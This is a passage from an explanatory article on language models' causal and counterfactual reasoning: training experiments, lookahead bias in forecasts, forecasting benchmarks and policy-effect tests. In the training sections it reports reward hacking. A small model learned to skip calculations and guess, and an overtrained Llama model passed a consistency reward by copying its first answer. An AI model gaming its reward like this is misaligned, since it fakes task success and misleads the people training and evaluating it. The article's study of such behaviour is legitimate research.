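In Gemma, patching the line breaks and indentation in the response recovered 11.4% of the effect. In DeepSeek, patching the final question in the prompt recovered 11.3%. Patching the question together with the line breaks and similar tokens (including punctuation in DeepSeek) recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens recovered much less, so these tokens carry part of the suggestion's influence. More than 80% of the effect remained after the patches, though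 Im and colleagues call the part these tokens carry substantial. The prompts contained a user's opinion rather than an altered premise, so a "what if" question might affect the models through different tokens.

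## Whether training can teach causal reasoning

Most of the models whose internals researchers have traced weren't trained specifically on causal questions, so the right training might remove their weaknesses. One objection is that training can't help if the training data don't contain the answer. This objection rests on a mathematical result about what observations and experiments can reveal.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

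Let X and U be fair coins that show 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can see U. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

| | Model A: Y = U | Model B: Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 0 or X = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 0 or 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Value of U, given X = 1 and Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of Y if X had been 0 | 1 | 0 |

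Suppose X is a drug and Y is recovery. In model A, the drug does nothing. In model B, it cures half of the patients and harms the other half, who would have recovered without it. A trial with 500 patients in each group would produce about 250 recoveries in each under either model. But if a patient took the drug and recovered, she would also have recovered without the drug under model A, but not under model B.

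In the earlier match and oxygen example, experiments could not distinguish the two cases but observation could, because fires are twice as common when one coin decides everything. Here, observation doesn't help either. A researcher could tell the models apart by measuring U, perhaps with a genetic test, but no amount of data on X and Y alone would be enough.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that this situation is normal. For almost every structural causal model, another model matches it on every question about association but differs on some question about intervention. Similarly, there is almost always another that matches it on every question about intervention but differs on some counterfactual. The exceptions are special cases. For example, if every treated patient recovers and every untreated patient dies, the trial does establish what would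 have happened to each patient otherwise.

The theorem shows only that some questions about a system can't be answered from data without further assumptions. Someone can still add an assumption, as the central bank's analyst did about which variables influence the bank's decision. The theorem also doesn't apply if the prompt supplies the equations, because the prompt then contains the missing information.

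*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows how much an assumption can add. It concerns systems that learn to predict the physical results of actions, such as where a boat will go if it takes a certain heading through a hidden current. Records of past trips reveal where each heading leads on average. They don't reveal where the boat would have gone on a different heading in the *same* current. But if the engine and the current push the boat separately, a short trip on the new heading would have ended at approximately

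y + μ(x′) − μ(x),

where y is the observed position, x is the actual heading, x′ is the alternative and μ is the average outcome that the system predicts. In four simulated environments, this correction raised the share of the variation in true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

For the coins, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. That is correct in model A but wrong in model B, where the effect of X depends entirely on U. The formula works for the boat because the physical assumption behind it is approximately true, but no one could have confirmed that assumption from the records of past trips.

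### Causal parrots and three replies

Matej Zečević and colleagues raised a similar doubt about language models in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They conjectured that when models answer causal questions correctly, it is because they have learned correlations between *statements* of causal facts. A model could then repeat a true claim without working out any effect. If so, models should struggle with causal systems nobody has written about. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on CLadder questions with invented words, which is hard to explain as reciting causal facts, although those questions also supplied the causal graph and the probabilities.

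One reply is that text includes the results of experiments as well as observations. The hierarchy theorem concerns data a system produces, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn from people who have already experimented on that system.

A model can learn causal effects from reports of experiments only if somebody did the relevant experiment and described it well. Liu, Yin and colleagues point out in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* that text rarely spells out complex causal structures, while computer code does so more often, through conditions such as "if". Even a thousand trial reports of the coin-flip drug would not show whether it saved a particular patient, though a correct account of the drug's mechanism would. Text can therefore teach a model to answer such counterfactual questions only where somebody has already worked out the mechanism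 or made a good assumption about it.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed that a system can also learn how to experiment from records of others doing it. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first tested which variables mattered and then used what it had found. The agents then discovered and used causal links that never appeared in their training data. Language models could also generalize such strategies after seeing a few examples with explanations. But the agents needed demonstrations of good experiments and the chance to intervene afterwards. A chatbot answering a question about Kennedy cannot intervene, and even a perfect experimenter could not tell models A and B apart.

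Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In principle, an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its decisions to each change, and that those decisions don't alter the conditions that determine how well they turn out.

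Their result is conditional, so it doesn't show that training on text will produce such an agent. Language models often do much worse when a rule or premise changes, which makes it doubtful that they meet the condition in general. The causal model recovered in the proof is also sufficient only for questions about interventions. An agent betting on Y after someone sets X would make the same bets under models A and B.

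These replies weaken the claim that a system trained on text can't learn about causes, but they don't show that current models have learned to reason about them. Researchers have tested this more directly by training models on causal questions.

### Learning counterfactuals from examples in the prompt

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of numbers instead of words. Each prompt contains up to 50 pairs of numbers that follow the rule

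y = βx + u.

The slope β is the same for all the pairs in a prompt, while the background term u varies from pair to pair. Neither value appears in the prompt, which ends with a question about what y would have been for one pair if x had been different. Suppose the slope is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7. Then u must be 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. Adding 2 × (5 − 3) to the observed 7 is equivalent, and is the formula that worked for the boat.

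With enough examples in the prompt, a 12-layer network came close to the lowest possible error. With 35 examples, 8-layer networks trained on other rules had a squared error of 1% to 2% of the variance of the correct answers for two curved rules, and 6% for a rule that multiplied x by u.

Without attention, the transformers did no better than always giving the average answer. That was almost inevitable, since a transformer has no other way to bring information from the examples to the question. But recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, learned the task without attention. When the researchers fixed the total number of attention heads in the transformers at eight, networks with four or eight layers did best. A network with all eight heads in one layer did not do noticeably better with 50 examples than with one. This makes sense if the network has to find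 the right pair in one step and use it in another.

The transformers made smaller errors when their training covered a wider variety of slopes and background terms. Variety may help explain why models trained on huge collections of text acquire such abilities, though these networks were not trained on text.

The result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the networks were trained on correct counterfactual answers, which real records don't contain. The background term also entered the rule in the same way for each network, so a network that had learned model A's rule would get every counterfactual wrong in model B. The study therefore shows that a transformer can learn abduction when its training fixes how the background factors work.

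### Practice on programs with hidden inputs

Computer programs can supply counterfactual answers on a large scale, because anyone can run a program again with one input changed and the others fixed. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, used this to create training questions. One of their programs takes a visible input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

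- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, the output is x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, the output is x × r.
- Otherwise, the output is r − x.

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20, and we want to know what it would have returned if x had been 10. An output of 23 is possible only if r = 3, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. Many of the programs return only the remainder after a division, so several values of r can fit the same output. If this program returned the remainder after dividing by 5, an output of 0 would fit r = 5, 6, 7 or 8, and a complete answer would list four possible results.

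Unlike base-9 addition, these questions require abduction. The researchers compared them with versions that revealed r, and found that even strong models did worse when r was hidden. They ran the same comparison on word problems. In one, an office lunch costs $68 per tray, less a 14% discount, plus an unknown fee for each tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when it was given the hidden amount and 68.6% when it wasn't. Finding the fee also adds a step to the arithmetic, so the gap doesn't show that abduction is harder for models than any other extra step.

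For the training experiment, Vashishtha and colleagues used three small Qwen2.5 models that could write out their reasoning, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version of each model imitated reasoning written by a stronger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it only if its final list of answers was exactly right. Both trained only on short programs built from "if" and "else". The table shows how often models gave the complete set of correct answers:

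| Model | Familiar type | Longer programs | Three hidden inputs | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, no such training | 17.2% | 29.9% | 34.8% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (the teacher) | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |
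| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on every type of program, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it outscored an untrained model more than four times its size. Imitation did not help on the word problems, but reinforcement learning improved scores on them at all three model sizes, although the training had included only code.

In the table, imitation helped on longer programs and, slightly, on programs with three hidden inputs. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the score on programs with loops, but the model was still wrong more than nine times out of ten. These results show a less extreme difference than the researchers' conclusion that imitation fails to generalize and reinforcement learning succeeds.

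Part of the gain may come from learning to list every possible answer. On longer programs, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of complete answers from 28.2% to 58.3%. Its score on a measure that gives partial credit rose less, though still substantially, from 54.9 to 75.0 out of 100.

To see whether the models had learned a better method, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate their reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning received the highest marks for planning, which meant inferring the hidden number r before applying the change, but they made more calculation errors on the unfamiliar programs. However, the marking instructions penalize models that start by trying every possible value of r. If r can only be a whole number from 2 to 8, testing all seven values against the observed output is a good way to do abduction.

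### Training on one rung and testing on another

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained language models on questions from all three rungs of causation. Each prompt describes ten binary variables, states which affect which, and gives all the probabilities. The language model has to calculate the probability of each value of one variable to within 0.01. Because the prompt specifies the whole causal model, the hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent the language model from answering, and it only has to do the calculation.

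The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 on 8,000 questions from each rung. Some learned by reinforcement learning and could write out their reasoning, while others trained on the answers alone and had to reply immediately. Scores before training are for models that could reason:

| Model and question type | Before training | Reinforcement | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, association | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
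| 7B, intervention | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| 32B, association | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| 32B, intervention | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 32B, counterfactual | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

Association questions were harder than intervention questions because working back from an observation to its causes usually takes more calculation than fixing a variable. Neither kind of training improved performance on counterfactual questions much.

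The low counterfactual scores were visible only because Lu and colleagues discarded questions on which the observation and the change made no measurable difference to the answer. That left 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions. On the full set, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.3% after reinforcement learning, which would have looked like a success even though a model could get most of those questions right while ignoring the premise.

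A standard way to solve the remaining questions is to draw two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for the altered case, that share the same background factors. The researchers found no use of this method in the reasoning they inspected, and describing it in the prompt made little difference. Yet even before training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 99.0% of a set of simple CLadder counterfactuals, which have three or four variables and fixed rules instead of probabilities. In the printed example, the observation directly gives the value of the only other cause, so there is nothing hidden to infer. The model's difficulty therefore seems to be calculating with uncertain background factors, which also makes it hard to take shortcuts through the counterfactual steps of abduction and prediction.

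Lu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct reasoning, because comparing models that could reason with models that had to answer immediately doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They collected this reasoning by letting the model attempt each training question 32 times. After this training, the model scored 75.8% on intervention and 40.4% on association, still 15 and 17 points below the version trained by reinforcement learning.

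Reinforcement learning depended on the model already succeeding some of the time. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rarely got an answer right by calculating. After training, it skipped the key calculation in about 80% of sampled responses, compared with 19% to 40% before. It had apparently learned that guessing brought about as much reward as calculating.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

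Both experiments needed questions with known answers, which are hard to produce for most subjects. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that doesn't need them, called double counterfactual consistency. Suppose Ana buys three tickets at $8 each. The model

1. answers the original question ($24);
2. changes something, such as the price to $10, and answers again ($30); and
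3. reverses the change and answers a third time.

If the first and third answers match, the response passes. Lin and colleagues used this test to compare models, to reject responses until one passed, and as a reward for further training. They tested six models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families. Getting a response that passed took about four attempts per question on average.

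Both the rejection method and the training substantially improved most models' scores on school mathematics problems with an added condition or a distracting fact. Training helped slightly more. Qwen3 models did worse on problems with a distracting fact because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning. They improved once the researchers removed the examples. On altered programming questions, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On ordinary school mathematics, the method helped little or not at all beyond what worked examples already did.

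The check is a weak test of counterfactual reasoning because the third question just repeats the original question, although Lin and colleagues argue that its answer depends on the second answer. A model could say that three $10 tickets cost $50, restore the price to $8, correctly answer $24 and pass, despite getting the only counterfactual wrong. A model could also fail for a reason unrelated to prediction, and in two of the failures the researchers print, the model had reversed the change incorrectly.

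The gains may also come from extra attempts. The comparison methods allowed one attempt at each question, while the rejection method allowed repeated attempts until two answers agreed. Asking the unchanged question twice and rejecting answers that disagreed would show whether the counterfactual step contributes anything.

When the check is used as a training reward, a model can exploit it by copying its first answer. Lin and colleagues found that a Llama model did this when they deliberately trained it for too long, and they recommend stopping training early. They also suggest generating the three answers separately, so that the model can't see the first when it writes the third, but this takes more computation.

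### A general skill or a better fit to the questions?

Higher scores on the trained type of question are, by themselves, weak evidence of causal reasoning. Models trained on CLadder learned its shortcuts, and fine-tuning on altered facts made one model worse at recognizing irrelevant premises. Transfer to other types of question is better evidence, and some transfer occurred in the experiments.

In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on intervention questions after reinforcement learning on association questions alone. Training on intervention questions produced only a slightly higher score, 90.4%. Training on counterfactual questions also raised the intervention score, to 86.3%, even though the model still failed most of the counterfactual questions that depended on the premise. The skills that transferred were probably those that all three question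 types require, such as adding up probabilities over several variables in manageable steps. These skills are useful for causal questions, but they don't amount to understanding the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it.

The transfer from programs to word problems in *Executable Counterfactuals* is more specific to counterfactuals. After training only on code, the model got better at word problems that required it to infer a hidden amount from what happened, keep it fixed and recalculate. The model seems to have learned a procedure that it can apply to new material. But the programs and the word problems both state exactly how the output depends on the hidden amount, so the model never had to decide what causes what.

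General training in reasoning may matter more than practice on counterfactuals. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the teacher in that experiment, is a version of Qwen2.5 32B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It solved 63.1% of the programs with loops, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B and 8.1% for the smaller model that had practiced counterfactuals. Its score also shows that imitation can generalize well if the examples are numerous and varied enough. The practice experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and a leading reasoning model might gain less from this practice because it can already follow the procedure.

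None of the three training experiments tested models on questions that leave the causal structure unstated. A stronger test would ask a model trained on programs about Professor Vance's music and the clouds, without giving it an equation, because following the familiar pattern there gives the wrong answer. If the model's score rose on such questions too, the training would have taught it something about causes as well as how to calculate with them.

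## Forecasts and policy predictions

Real forecasting questions seldom come with an equation that gives the answer, but their outcomes eventually become known. A model can write a convincing account of next year's economy, and anyone can check it a year later. To avoid the wait, researchers often test models on past events. For example, they show a model a news story from 2020 and score its prediction against what happened next. However, the model's training data may already include that outcome.

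On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama 3.3 70B whether Kodak's shares went up or down on 29 July 2020. Given only the company's name, stock symbol and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If the same model were given the loan announcement and forecast a rise, nobody could tell whether it had reasoned from the news or remembered the outcome. Lookahead bias occurs when remembered outcomes make a model seem better at forecasting than it is.

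The obvious remedy, telling the model that it is July 2020 and that it must ignore anything later, is itself an altered premise that is hard to follow. The model has to identify which of its information dates from after July 2020 and keep it out of the answer, but much of that information has no date attached. For example, a model may associate a bank's name with failure without any indication that people only began to make that association in 2008.

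Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, cite a study in which a model was told to ignore what it knew, but a 52% gap remained between its simulated ignorance and true ignorance. In another study they cite, models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary. Hiding company names removes only some cues, but it can also help for a different reason. In one study, a model's trading results on past data improved once the names were hidden, which suggests that familiar names had been distracting it.

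### Measuring lookahead bias

Gao and colleagues split the problem into two questions: does the model remember the outcome, and does that memory reach the forecast? For the first, they use the date-only query from the Kodak example. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers add the probabilities of the two definite answers:

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

LAP ("lookahead propensity") is near 1 when the model gives a definite answer and near 0 when it responds that it doesn't know. Llama's average LAP was well above zero for the years its training text covered and fell almost to zero for dates after that text ended in December 2023. The date-only answers alone predicted share prices to some extent.

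For the second question, the researchers had the model judge whether a headline was good or bad for a company's shares, then fitted the equation

return = a + bF + cLAP + d(F × LAP) + error,

where F is the model's forecast and the return is the next day's change in the share price. If d is positive, the forecasts predict returns more strongly where the model claims to remember the outcome. A one-step improvement in the model's verdict, such as from neutral to good, went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 points to that effect, or about a third. When the model used transcripts of company earnings calls to predict investment two quarters ahead, the corresponding increase was 12%. Neither result remained significant for dates after the training cutoff.

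The first part of the test is more convincing than the second. Newspapers write most about the largest price moves, so the days a model remembers are probably days when prices moved a lot. On such days, a reader with no memory of the events who correctly read the headline as good news would also see an unusually large rise. The comparison with later dates can't fully rule out this explanation, because LAP is close to zero for nearly every company after the cutoff, leaving little variation for estimating d.

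A cleaner approach is to use a model whose training data ends before the outcome. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text collected up to its cutoff. The models labeled 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, without reasoning at length.

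When the researchers gave each year's headlines to the model whose training ended the year before, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's label was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model labeled all the headlines, the return was 0.330 points higher. Knowledge of the future seems to add about 0.05 points, an increase of about a sixth. Some of that difference could come from better general ability, since the 2024 model also does slightly better than the earliest model on ordinary language tests.

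Yan and colleagues report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points. It comes from an equation that, apart from adjustments for company and date, is

return = β<sub>1</sub>s<sub>f</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>b</sub> − s<sub>f</sub>) + error,

where s<sub>f</sub> is the verdict of the model that can't know the outcome and s<sub>b</sub> is the verdict of the 2024 model. The premium is β<sub>2</sub> scaled by how much the two verdicts typically differ. But β<sub>2</sub> would also be positive for any second reader who noticed something the first had missed, whether or not that reader knew the future. Two models with the same cutoff and different random starting points would show how much of the premium comes from simply having a second opinion.

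Arunkumar and colleagues assembled a much smaller dataset of 429 statements and minutes that the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee released between 2000 and early 2026. They first gave the models only a date and asked whether economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some models that could not have known the answer scored as high as 0.64, apparently because they associate certain periods with growth. A score above 0.5 therefore does not by itself show that a model remembers the actual growth figures.

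Six of seven modern open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, beat a family of date-limited models on the same questions. The researchers then had the models read the Federal Reserve's documents and fed the results into a system that estimates growth from the data available at the time, producing 150 monthly estimates covering 50 quarters. Using models that might remember the outcome changed the error by a few percent, but the smallest difference the test could reliably detect ranged from 8.8% to 13.1%. The error rose or fell depending on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021. The study therefore leaves open whether memory of the outcomes affected the forecasts. Fifty quarters are too few to settle the question, whereas Yan and colleagues had tens of thousands of headlines.

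### Four memory tests for a currency strategy

A researcher who wants to use a model on past data has to judge what such tests can establish. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o nearly 175,000 economic announcements from 1996 to 2024 and asked whether each would strengthen or weaken the country's currency. Buying the two currencies with the best recent balance of news and selling the two with the worst would have produced a return of more than 0.7 times its volatility each year. DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results. Izadyar ran four tests for memory:

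1. GPT-4o tried to name the year of each announcement and was right only 5.6% of the time. Guessing at random among 29 years would give about 3.4%.
2. GPT-3.5's training text ends in September 2021, two years before GPT-4o's. Its relative performance did not drop significantly in those two years, as it should have if memory were important.
3. The model could not recall how economic indicators had correlated with later currency returns.
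4. A portfolio built from the currency returns the model claimed to remember had no relation to the strategy's returns.

The second test has little data, like the growth forecasts, because two years contain few monthly returns. The third and fourth detect only memories that the model can state when asked. The best evidence that the model wasn't remembering outcomes is probably the prompt, which gave the indicator's name and its actual, previous and expected values but no date, so little in it would identify a particular month. GPT-4o may still have learned which kinds of news tend to move currencies by training on later economic writing that an investor in 1996 could not have read.

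### Questions nobody can answer yet

Forecasting contests avoid lookahead bias by asking about events that haven't happened. The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (p − o)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between superforecasters and several systems was no longer statistically significant. The leading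 system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how well they would do on today's questions. In *Not So Fast*, the superforecasting company Good Judgment objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

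ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current price, which is itself a good forecast. In a recount of 527 forecasters, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore come from staying close to the market price.

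Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as a team of the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bots against professionals |
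|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots had larger margins on the questions they won, according to Metaculus's analysis of that season. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

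Most of the best bots are specialized systems. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots, which gave GPT-5.1 a news search and let it reason at length, missed the top ten in the spring contest. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. Even so, these contests are strong evidence that AI systems can forecast new events about as well as very skilled people, and memory of the outcomes can't explain their accuracy.

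### What will happen and what a decision would change

To win a contest like these, a forecaster needs to know which events tend to occur together. Suppose a contest asks for the chance of a recession if the invented central bank cuts rates at its next meeting, and cancels the question if it doesn't. Without further information about the economy, the right answer is 34.6%, the observed rate of recession after a cut, which is high because the bank mostly cuts in bad times. To decide whether to cut, the board needs to know the effect of a cut, which lowers the risk from 25% to 18.5%.

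Over the thousand meetings in the example, forecasters who see only the bank's decision would get these average Brier scores:

| Forecaster | After a cut | After no cut | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the observed rates | 34.6% | 12.5% | 0.158 |
| Ignores the decision | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0.169 |
| Gives the effect of imposing each decision | 18.5% | 25.0% | 0.177 |

The forecaster who answers the board's question correctly ranks last. A contest that scores conditional forecasts against what happened would therefore train people, or models, to give the board the wrong advice.

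Alexander makes the same point about elections. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already doing badly, a Democratic victory predicts a weak economy without causing it. Alexander suggests asking an AI for many conditional forecasts that also specify other facts, such as the earlier state of the economy. This is a form of the adjustment formula, so the choice of facts matters in the same way. The forecasts should specify the state of the economy before the election but not the stock market's reaction to the result.

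AI systems may not yet be good even at ordinary conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. Commercial services already sell both kinds of answer. In its documentation for *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use one function for "what happens if the world turns out this way" and another for choices they control. Having separate functions makes it clearer which kind of question the customer is asking, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

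Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one option is taken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes accuracy on observable cases from accuracy on counterfactual ones. The difference matters most when the forecast influences the decision. If a board reads that a cut would cause a recession and so never cuts, no outcome will ever show whether the forecast was wrong.

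### Testing interventions in a strategy game

Researchers can save a computer game, change one thing and play out both versions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The paper distinguishes three kinds of forecast: P(Y), the probability that Y happens; P(Y | X), the probability of Y in worlds where X occurs naturally; and P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y after someone edits X into the saved game.

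In small trials, researchers switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast better on average when told about the change. A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with an empty one, but worsened to 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic, so the model reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than answering 50% every time, so the reaction doesn't look like an accurate prediction.

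Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built a much larger test from 475 Freeciv worlds. Eleven models, all with reasoning turned on, forecast quantities such as each civilization's wealth and number of cities. They then forecast the same quantities after an edit to the game. If d is the true effect of an edit and d̂ is the effect the model predicts, the score for effects is

1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

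A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If an edit adds two cities and the model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so it would have done better to predict no change. For ordinary forecasts, 0 means no better than a reference forecast that extends past trends. These are some of the results:

| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Effects of edits |
|---|---|---|
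| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.13 |

All eleven models beat the trend on ordinary forecasts, but they predicted the effects of edits less accurately than someone who always predicted no change. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. Their main problem was that they overreacted. The researchers also made placebo edits, which had almost no effect on the game or none that mattered to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its forecasts as much for these as for real edits, and Claude Opus 5 changed them 88% as much. Similarly, the most common error in rewritten stories was changing events that the altered premise would not affect.

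Li and colleagues conclude that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't reliably carry over to interventions. That is true of the level of performance, but the two skills are related. Across the eleven models, the published scores for ordinary forecasts and for effects correlate at about 0.7, so better forecasters were generally less wrong about effects too.

Ignorance of the game also explains part of the failure. The researchers had modified Freeciv, so a model's stored knowledge of it could be wrong. When Sol had a manual describing the rules and regularities from other worlds, its score for effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and its reaction to placebo edits fell to 14% of its reaction to real ones. Sol could evidently reason about interventions far better with this description, but nobody has a comparable manual for a national economy.

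### Policies with known effects

Economists have measured the effects of many policies, using randomized trials or accidents of timing and geography that work like trials. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) used 40 of these results to test GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at their default settings. Some of the results match intuition, such as the finding that people use more health care when public insurance covers them. Others contradict it. For example, when daycare centers began to fine parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine made lateness feel like a service they could buy.

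The models answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, but that average combines two very different kinds of question. On 14 yes-or-no questions, they scored 98.7%. The correct answer to at least 13 of those was "no", so a model that always said no would have scored at least 93%. The other 26 questions asked whether something would increase, decrease or not change significantly. Accuracy on these was 68.2% for results that match intuition, 69.0% for results that contradict it and 72.9% for ambiguous cases. Random guessing would give about 33%.

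The prompt made much more difference than the type of result:

| Prompt | All 26 questions | Counterintuitive results only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Detailed reasoning template | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Analysts supposedly agree that there was no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on questions whose results match intuition and by 13.8 points on those whose results contradict it. He calls this a paradox and argues that written reasoning only partly overcomes a model's initial tendency toward the intuitive answer, but it helped in both groups. Averaged over all five prompts, GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counterintuitive questions right and GPT-4.1 only 43.2%, so the weakness is not common to all four models.

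A harder problem is that the models had probably read about these policies. The chosen cases were prominent enough to appear in training text, so a correct answer may come from memory, as it may for Kodak's share price. Memory would also help explain why the plain question produced similar scores for both groups. A model that relied on intuition alone should do badly on surprising results, but people write about those results most, so a model may remember them.

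He argues against simple recall because accuracy had no clear relation to a study's citation count. But the test covered only 40 well-known cases, so it could easily miss such a relation. Models did get the heavily cited daycare study right only 39% of the time, which shows that they don't always use famous results. Some of the answers scored as correct are also disputed. Accuracy was lowest, at 38%, on whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime, which researchers still debate.

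A stronger test would be to have models predict the results of randomized experiments before publication. Randomization would ensure that the results reflected the effect of an intervention, and they could not have been in the models' training data.

### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to compare the model's accuracy on events after its training ended with its accuracy on older ones. For an older event, the user can first ask for the outcome, giving only a name and a date. If the model is confident and correct, its forecast of that event is poor evidence of foresight. If it answers "unknown", a fuller description may still lead it to recall the outcome. Web search should be off for such tests, or limited to pages from before the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on past questions in which 1.65% of search results leaked later information, even though its designers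 were looking for leaks.

Related forecasts should also agree with one another. A user can ask separately for the chance of a rate cut, the chance of a recession with and without one, and the overall chance of a recession. The answers should satisfy

P(recession) = P(cut) × P(recession | cut) + P(no cut) × P(recession | no cut).

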